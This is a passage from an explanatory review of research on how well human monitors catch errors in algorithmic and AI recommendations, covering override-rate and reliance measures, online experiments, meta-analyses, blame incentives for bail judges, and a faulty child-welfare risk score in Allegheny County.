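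Some standards can't be used to classify individual outputs as correct or incorrect. If fairness means that the bank approves equal shares of men and women, no single refusal can be identified as unfair. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring group fairness as a task for people who look at aggregate data over days or weeks.

Langer and colleagues also describe features of the task, the system and the person that may affect discernment or the threshold. For a loan officer, these could include the time she has for each file, whether her screen shows the program's inputs, and how much lending experience she has. A warning from management about discrimination may change only her threshold, so that she overrides more refusals without getting any better at recognising the unfair ones.

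Their paper is theoretical, but others have used its theory in experiments. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the task presented information significantly affected how well they detected errors.

### What an override rate can show

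Institutions often know how many outputs their monitors override, but not how many of those overrides were right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how little can follow from the first number. In their example, an AI system makes ten recommendations, seven correct and three wrong, and the person overrides three:

| Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Final accuracy |
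|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 40% |

The override rate is 30% in every row, the same as the system's error rate, which might reassure an auditor. But someone who overrode 30% of the recommendations at random would average 58% accuracy, compared with 70% from accepting them all. Random overrides lower accuracy on average whenever the system is right more than half the time.

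Schoeffer and colleagues prove, however, that a person whose override rate is more than twice the system's error rate must lower accuracy. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, a person can correctly override at most 10% of its outputs, so once the override rate passes 20%, more than half of the overrides must be wrong. There is no equivalent lower limit, although a low override rate does cap how much harm a monitor can do. Anyone who applies the upper limit needs to know the system's error rate.

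A rise in accuracy can be just as ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a person who overrides half of the recommendations of a system that is 70% accurate, cannot tell which are wrong, and so reaches 50% accuracy. With one type of explanation, he accepts only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With another, he accepts 90%, and the 10% he overrides are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although he corrects every error with the first explanation and none with the second.

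They therefore propose a score for the quality of reliance. It runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible with a given number of overrides, to 1, for the highest. In most realistic cases, the score is the share of overrides that are right if there are fewer overrides than errors, and h, the share of errors that the person overrides, if there are more. The score is useful for comparing people who override equally often. But it doesn't measure only discernment, because someone who overrides at random can raise h, and with it the score, by overriding more.

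### Two ways to measure appropriate reliance

h and f also leave out what the monitor would have decided alone. The newer measures of reliance, which Raees and Papangelis group under the "appropriateness" view, count only the cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice. There are two of them:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person switched to the advice, among those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
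- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where the person kept the first judgement, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both would ideally be 100%. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this kind of standard because it judges each choice by its outcome. A person who follows advice that is 90% likely to be right has chosen well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The framework instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

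To illustrate their method, suppose a program is right about 900 of 1,000 loan applications. Two officers, Ann and Ben, each judge all the applications before seeing the program's recommendations. Their first judgements happen to be identical, and 800 are right. They disagree with the program on 260 applications, of which the program is right about 180 and the officers about 80. Sixty of these applications include a letter about a new job, and the officers are right about 50 of them. They are right about only 30 of the other 200, and nothing in those applications shows which 30.

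An ideal decision-maker would trust the officers' judgement on the 60 files with a letter and the program on the other 200, and would make 940 correct decisions. Always accepting the program gives 900, so using the officers' judgement can add at most 40. Ann keeps her own judgement on all 60 files with a letter, but also on 40 of the others. Ben keeps his on 60 files, which is the ideal number, but he chooses them badly and is right on only 30.

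| | Ideal | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on which they follow the program, out of 260 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 940 | 912 | 900 |
| Relative AI reliance | 94% | 76% | 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | 63% | 70% | 38% |

We can't tell from the two percentages alone who did better. Ben scores higher on one and Ann on the other, and to work out the effect on accuracy we also need to know that the first percentage applies to 180 files and the second to 80. Ann even scores higher than the ideal decision-maker on self-reliance, because she keeps more of her correct judgements, but she does so by also keeping many wrong ones.

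Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the algorithm too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here does not refer to unfair treatment. To separate the two losses, they ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the algorithm as often as the real person did. With Ann's 160 files, nobody could do better than her 912, so her shortfall of 28 is all reliance loss. Ben followed the algorithm as often as he should have, so his shortfall of 40 is all discrimination loss.

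Reliance loss resembles a badly placed threshold, and discrimination loss resembles poor discernment. The two losses also have different remedies. Ann might benefit from learning how often the program is right when she disagrees with it, whereas Ben needs help recognising which disagreements he is likely to be right about.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, so telling them to be more sceptical in general would hardly have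 helped.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding the participants' judgement to the AI's. No display could therefore have made the participants useful monitors, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

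The method's weak point is how it estimates the ideal decision-maker's performance. Because every hotel review or defendant is unique, nobody can observe how often the algorithm is right about identical cases. The main estimates treat the experimental data as the full truth, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be and probably inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

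Both approaches require the person's judgement before seeing the recommendation, which few workplaces record. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real monitors see the recommendation from the start. Asking monitors for a first judgement might also change what they do next, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given.

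## Which outputs do people override in experiments, and why those?

To see which outputs people override, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and can record every change. Sele and Chugunova's experiment used such tasks. It also included a group who could not change the outputs, so comparing the groups shows how the changes affected accuracy.

### Adjusting predictions of test scores

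Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict American high school students' percentiles in a national maths test. A percentile of 70 means that a student did better than 70% of those who took the test. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles, each with nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family background. Each profile came with a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person who had done the task earlier. The recommendations from the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

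One group of 108 participants had to submit the recommended figure unchanged. The other 184 could change it freely. Their answer form already contained the figure, so accepting it took no effort. Nobody found out during the experiment whether a prediction was right, but more accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

The participants who could change the figures did slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the other group. They were not rubber-stamping, since they changed 63% of the recommendations, by about 11 percentiles each time. But they did not concentrate on the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova counted the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors:

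| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that participants changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

If we count a large error as a wrong output and a smaller one as acceptable, h is 60% and f is 64%. This gives a d′ of about −0.1, so the participants had no discernment. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

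### Was there anything to notice?

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose a student's profile suggests the 50th percentile, but the student scored in the 85th. The participants had the same nine facts as the model, and those facts may not distinguish this student from a similar one who scored in the 52nd. The gap may be ordinary variation among students with the same profile, like the 20 defaults among 100 borrowers who each had a 20% risk. If so, the participants had no sign that this prediction was badly wrong.

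This would explain why they did not change recommendations with large errors more often, but not why they changed them less often. That difference is only four percentage points, though, and because everyone saw the same 20 profiles, the least accurate quarter is only about five students. Anything unusual about those five could have produced the gap. For example, several of them may have had very high or very low recommendations, which participants were less likely to change. Extreme recommendations also have more room to be wrong, since a recommendation of 50 can be off by at most 50 percentiles and a recommendation of 80 by as much as 80.

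The participants' changes were also better than random. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, moving 63% of the figures by 11 percentiles in a random direction would have raised the average error to almost 19. The actual average error was 18.0, which suggests that participants moved the figures in the right direction somewhat more often than not, but too far, so smaller changes might have done no harm.

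The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people can improve on a formula by looking at the same facts, and its result matches Grove and Meehl's. Many real monitors also work from the same file as the algorithm. But the experiment provides little evidence about a loan officer who has a payslip that contradicts the program's input. Sele and Chugunova point out that expertise and better information could change the result. They add that experts might also do worse than the participants, because experts tend to rely less on advice.

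### Judging how accurate an algorithm is

A monitor who can't spot individual errors might still learn how far to trust the algorithm in general. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in two online experiments. In one, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial, and in the other, 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some saw only a description of the person, while others also saw an algorithm's estimate in one of five formats.

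Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect score is 1. In the simplest format, which just showed the algorithm's number, the averages were:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participants who saw its estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the estimate helped, but participants would have done better still by copying it.

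Two experiments with five formats each gave Green and Chen ten groups in which to look for three abilities:

- Knowing one's own accuracy. In no group were the more confident participants more accurate, and in two they were less accurate.
- Knowing the algorithm's accuracy. Participants saw different sets of 40 cases, so the algorithm did better for some than for others. In no group did people who had seen it do well rate it more highly, and in three groups they rated it lower.
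- Relying on the algorithm more when its estimate was better. This happened in one group, which judged loans and saw explanations of the estimates. In three groups the opposite happened.

Most participants could hardly have passed the last two tests, because they never learned the outcomes. No one can tell whether an estimate of 30% was good without knowing whether the defendant misbehaved.

The groups that saw the outcome of each case after giving their estimate had 40 results to learn from, but still could not rate the algorithm's accuracy. Their own predictions also got worse, with scores of 0.751 for defendants and 0.779 for borrowers. The score for defendants was no better than the score without the algorithm.

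The reason seems to be a misunderstanding of probability. For the first defendant, 42.9% of these participants gave exactly the algorithm's figure. For the other 39, an average of 26.4% did, and more of the estimates were 0% or 100%. After seeing the first outcome, which could only be a yes or a no, many apparently concluded that a good prediction should be equally definite. So it is far from certain that outcome feedback would have helped Sele and Chugunova's participants.

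Green and Chen's participants were lay people, not judges or loan officers, and the experiments date from March 2019. Similar results have since appeared in a much larger body of work.

### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the system's help. The review expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

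The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. Where the AI system was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). Where the person was more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks:

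| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the system got 27 of every 100 images wrong, and participants must have corrected at least 17 of those. In the hotel task, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the algorithm's. If they are right, people monitor best on tasks they already do well, where an institution has the least reason to use an algorithm.

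Most of these experiments resemble monitoring, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a loan officer does. Neither explanations nor information about the system's confidence made a significant difference on average. But the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

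There was some reason to think that the losses were disappearing. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. An update by the same three researchers goes against this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and drew on an almost entirely different set of studies, yet the pattern was similar:

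| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure in the update comes from only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, because few of the studies tested the AI system alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Both reviews give only the net effect of people's involvement, not how many wrong outputs people corrected or how many correct ones they overturned.

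Another possibility is that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants learned the outcomes. Feedback combined with explanations was associated with gains over the better of the human or the AI alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with losses. But studies with feedback may differ from the others in many other ways. Green and Chen randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and found that it did harm.

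In most of this research the output is a single number, label or recommendation. Two studies instead looked at people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and leave behind finished work or a long record of steps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people programming with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 such tasks, and in 79% of the failures for which they rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 people judging whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They checked half of the answers with a plain record of the agent's steps and screenshots, and half with a new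 display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Judging by the published figures, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They rarely rejected correct answers, doing so for two of 24 with the plain record and none with the new display. The new display made them more confident about the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

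### Why people leave wrong outputs alone

The most familiar explanation is automation bias. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an overview by researchers in the field, cites flight simulations in which experienced pilots made dangerous decisions because they followed faulty automated advice, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers because they followed flawed software recommendations.

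Sele and Chugunova tested whether people treat nearly identical recommendations differently when they come from a model rather than another person. Participants changed the model's figures as often as the person's. When they did, they moved the person's figure by about 11.4 percentiles and the model's by 10.5. Sele and Chugunova call this automation bias, but the difference is less than one percentile. Participants also had no evidence that the model was wrong, so they were not ignoring such evidence.

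A pre-filled answer might have a similar effect through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Sele and Chugunova filled in the recommendation for everyone who could change it, so we can't tell from their experiment how much this mattered. Green and Chen showed some participants the algorithm's estimate next to an empty form and gave others a form with the estimate already selected. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Seeing the number may be enough to anchor people, even when it isn't filled in for them.

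Courts provide more direct evidence that people follow mistaken recommendations. A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright describes in the paper discussed below, used cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences judges gave. The judges may have anchored on the recommended sentence, trusted the calculation, or wanted the protection of an official figure.

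People may also stop looking carefully when they rarely find an error. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. An obvious failure seems to have made people alert for a short time.

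This is thin evidence, because the 11 tasks came from six people. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment also contained a fault, which is very different from reviewing a program that is wrong 2% of the time. A better test would vary how often errors occur while keeping them equally easy to notice. It would also need to measure discernment, since a sensible monitor who raises her threshold when errors become rare will miss a larger share of them even if she is just as attentive.

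Caseload is a plausible cause with even weaker experimental support. Some of the same interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry. In the programming tasks, people who found the hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. But people who found the fault then had to fix it, which may explain part of the extra time. To measure the effect of caseload, researchers would need to randomly assign monitors different numbers of files. The volume targets in the Robodebt scheme fit the caseload explanation, but they don't show how much of the poor checking was due to caseload.

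### Why people override correct outputs

Algorithm aversion is the usual explanation for why people reject good advice from algorithms. In experiments that Sele and Chugunova discuss, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was better than the alternative. People who had not seen its mistakes were indifferent or preferred it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people forgive human errors more easily than algorithmic ones.

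This theory can't explain why Sele and Chugunova's participants changed so many figures. They preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human, never saw it make a mistake, and changed the human's figures as often as the algorithm's. The theory fits Green and Chen's feedback groups better, because they departed from the algorithm's figures after seeing a single outcome. But they shifted toward 0% and 100%, which suggests that they misunderstood what a probability is rather than disliked the algorithm.

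People can also give an algorithm too little weight without having anything against algorithms, because they combine the evidence badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. If a radiologist and a program both read the same blurred scan, their opinions are not independent, because the blur could have misled both.

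People may also override outputs because they want to contribute to the decision. The In-Mind article argues that someone who is legally and ethically responsible for a decision feels a strong need to add something to it, and that just approving the algorithm's output feels wrong even when it would be best. The article offers this as opinion and does not test it.

Sele and Chugunova's results are compatible with it. Their participants changed most of the recommendations, although they had no information that the model lacked. They were also more confident in their predictions than the people who could not make changes (48 compared with 41 on a scale of 100), although their predictions were slightly less accurate. But perhaps they believed they could improve the figures and wanted the bonus. The experiment also showed them an answer they could edit, and some may have taken that as a hint to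 edit it.

A monitor's threshold for overriding is too low whether she wrongly believes that she can beat the algorithm or needs to feel useful, but the reason matters for what an institution should do. Seeing her own record might correct the false belief, whereas a monitor who needs to feel useful may go on making changes anyway.

### Blame

So far we have assumed that monitors want the right decision and sometimes misjudge it. A monitor may also know the right decision and avoid it because of what will happen to her if it goes wrong.

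McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. Their example is a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have behaved has a cost c₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or misses court has a cost c₂. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the judge should release the defendant if the risk of misconduct is no higher than

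c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, the limit is 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, which the judge bears only if he makes a mistake and had gone against the algorithm's recommendation. Call it D₂ when he releases someone against a recommendation to jail, and D₁ when he jails someone against a recommendation to release. The limit becomes

- c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + D₂) when the algorithm recommends jail, and
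- (c₁ + D₁)/(c₁ + c₂ + D₁) when it recommends release.

With a D₂ of 5, the first limit falls to 10%. Suppose the judge learns something reassuring in court and, after also weighing the recommendation, puts the risk at 15%. He should release the defendant, and would if he considered only the public interest, but he follows the recommendation to jail. With a D₁ of 1, the second limit rises to about 33%, so he would release a defendant with a 30% risk whom he ought to detain.

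The judge has the same discernment and information as before, but the personal penalty raises his threshold for overriding, so some of his private information never affects the decision. This defeats one of the main reasons for having a monitor. The penalty could come from audits or public criticism. McLaughlin and Spiess show that it could also arise from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, if the judge treats the recommendation as his point of comparison.

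Evidence for this is hard to find because a recommendation usually brings new information. Judges who change their decisions after receiving one may simply have learned something about the defendant. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case where recommendations were introduced without any change to the risk scoring. In Kentucky, court officers presented new arrests to judges by phone and could mention whether a scoring system rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who already knew that a defendant was rated moderate risk therefore learned nothing more about him from the recommendation.

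The law changed judges' decisions, which it should not have done if recommendations worked only by informing judges. Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing, and found that release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. It also rose among defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

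The law also complicated the comparison by requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, based on how decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation stays the same. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

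Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges by shifting part of the blame to whoever designed it if someone they release commits a crime. She gives supporting anecdotes, such as judges in New York who routinely said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. But her data don't include judges' reasons for their decisions. They may have thought it right to follow the recommendation because they took it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. Or they may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In the paper's abstract at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, she concludes more cautiously that the results are consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which covers blame and several other motives.

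Elections provide a different test because they change public scrutiny of judges but not the information the algorithm uses. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges seem to have shifted their thresholds temporarily without clearly improving their decisions.

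Fear of blame would explain this, but so would a general wish to look tough. Albright mentions that the same three economists had earlier found that judges became harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. A judge who becomes harsher with everyone will also follow more recommendations to detain, whether or not he cares about contradicting an algorithm. A stronger test would be to check whether, before an election, judges also follow more recommendations to release.

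If blame does matter, judges should correct some kinds of wrong output less often than others. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved if released. A judge who fears blame will therefore follow many wrong recommendations to detain, but he can override a correct recommendation to release with little risk to himself. In Kentucky, even after the law changed, judges required money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the recommendation was to do neither.

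## Do overrides by judges, caseworkers, managers and doctors improve decisions?

Judges, caseworkers, managers and doctors have training and experience that most participants in experiments lack, and their overrides affect real people. Records of their overrides should therefore be the best evidence on whether overrides help, but these records are hard to interpret because an override often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

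### The missing outcomes

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and the judge detains 12 of them. Those 12 might have missed court or committed a crime if released, or they might have caused no trouble. The court's records look the same either way. When the judge instead releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court can observe whether that person misses court or commits a crime.

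Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get a "label", or known outcome. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

One way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. But if a judge detained a man because he had threatened a witness, which the score doesn't take into account, he was probably more dangerous than other people with his score. The method assumes that the judge's private information has no value, which is what the research is supposed to test.

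When Angelova and colleagues made no assumptions, they could conclude from their bail data only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

Judges may also care about things other than risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may agree that the offender is unlikely to reoffend but think he deserves the punishment. In that case, the decision should not be counted as a bad prediction. Bail decisions are easier to study because their purpose can be much narrower. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

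### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and another for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

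Cases went to whichever judge was on shift. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it was therefore practically a matter of chance who got a strict judge and who got a lenient one. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. It means that all the judges face similar defendants on average, so a lenient judge's records reveal outcomes that a strict judge's records hide. The method works like this:

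1. Take all the defendants with risk scores at or below some cut-off. These are the people the algorithm would release if the city set the cut-off there. The aim is to find out how many of them would misbehave if judges released every one.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group she released and how many of those people misbehaved. Suppose judges who released 80% of the group saw misconduct by 12% of the people they released, and judges who released 90% saw 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, which is the estimate for the whole group.
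3. Repeat this for other cut-offs. This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants and 17% of them misbehave, while the algorithm's rate would have been 14%, her choices added three percentage points.
5. Allow for luck. A judge with few cases can look good or bad by chance, so Angelova and colleagues estimate how many judges are really worse than the algorithm, instead of counting those who appear to be.

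Because of the fourth step, a judge isn't scored lower just for wanting to release more or fewer people than the algorithm. The second step relies most on assumptions, since it requires the line's trend to continue beyond the most lenient judges. But many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so for low cut-offs the line is extended only a short way.

### What the bail judges' overrides did

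On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had drawn lots to choose the same number of people to release.

Angelova and colleagues report the 90% and 10% figures again in the 2025 version of the paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and write that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The figures of 2.4 points and nearly 70% come from their 2023 working paper.

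The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with chance, because the 90% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points and the 69% figure for chance has a standard error of 14. The true share in the comparison with chance could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

We can see why the second figure is so uncertain by working out what it implies about the detained defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. The extended line suggests that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. If both rates are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate were 15.9%, the detained defendants would have been as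 risky as the released ones, and at 16.7% they would have been somewhat riskier.

When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so a focus on the most serious crimes does not explain the judges' worse performance. The share rose to 95% when they used a more sophisticated algorithm.

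Studies of other bail data also find errors in judges' predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Judges were most likely to release a high-risk defendant if the current charge was minor. Rambachan (2024) used the same data but assumed less about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because the 20% is a minimum, it doesn't conflict with the 90%, but it gives an idea of how much the larger figure depends on assuming that judges care only about misconduct.

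The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had little opportunity to learn anything that the algorithm did not use. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. At the hearing, the defendant appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Judges who question defendants and hear from their lawyers might do better.

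### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues estimated the probability that each judge did worse than the algorithm. They classed judges as weaker if that probability was at least 90% and as better otherwise, so the better group includes some judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. Even so, compared with the algorithm, misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the better group as a whole and 3.5 points higher under the weaker judges.

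Luck does not fully explain these differences. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For every percentage point by which a judge was predicted from her earlier cases to do worse than the algorithm, she did about 0.7 points worse on average in her later cases.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores. The two groups also did not clearly differ in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

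The two groups of judges also used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict from those inputs whom the judges would release. The two models' choices had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges had a lower misconduct rate than their model, while the weaker judges had a higher rate than theirs. Something outside the algorithm's inputs apparently helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones, although inconsistency could also explain why the weaker judges did worse than their model.

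The written reports contain some clues about what that was. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both indicate a higher risk.

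Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's short summary of the study, includes a graph showing the weaker judges' release rate down about 12 points by the second shift and back to normal by the fourth.

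The better judges' advantage may come partly from the conditions they set for release, as well as from better prediction. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money for release, whereas better judges were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, they account for some of the better judges' advantage, and an algorithm that only chooses whom to release would not reproduce that part. The study does not separate the effect of these conditions from that of better prediction.

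### Call workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how professionals treat scores that are certainly wrong. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children would later go into care or be the subject of another report. The highest-risk calls got a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

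The county later discovered that the software had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs, such as a zero where a family had a history with the authorities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones the workers saw.

Workers identified many of the calls that the software had scored too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% when it was not. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the workers saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

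The investigations suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But this evidence is incomplete in much the same way as the bail records, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers closed.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all the calls that displayed it and 43% of those that displayed it by mistake. A wrong label was therefore only about a quarter more likely than the average label to be overridden. At lower displayed scores, workers showed little sign of recognising overestimates.

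Workers may have feared blame for ignoring a high score more than blame for an unnecessary investigation. The need for a supervisor's approval would also discourage them from ignoring a high score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test these explanations.

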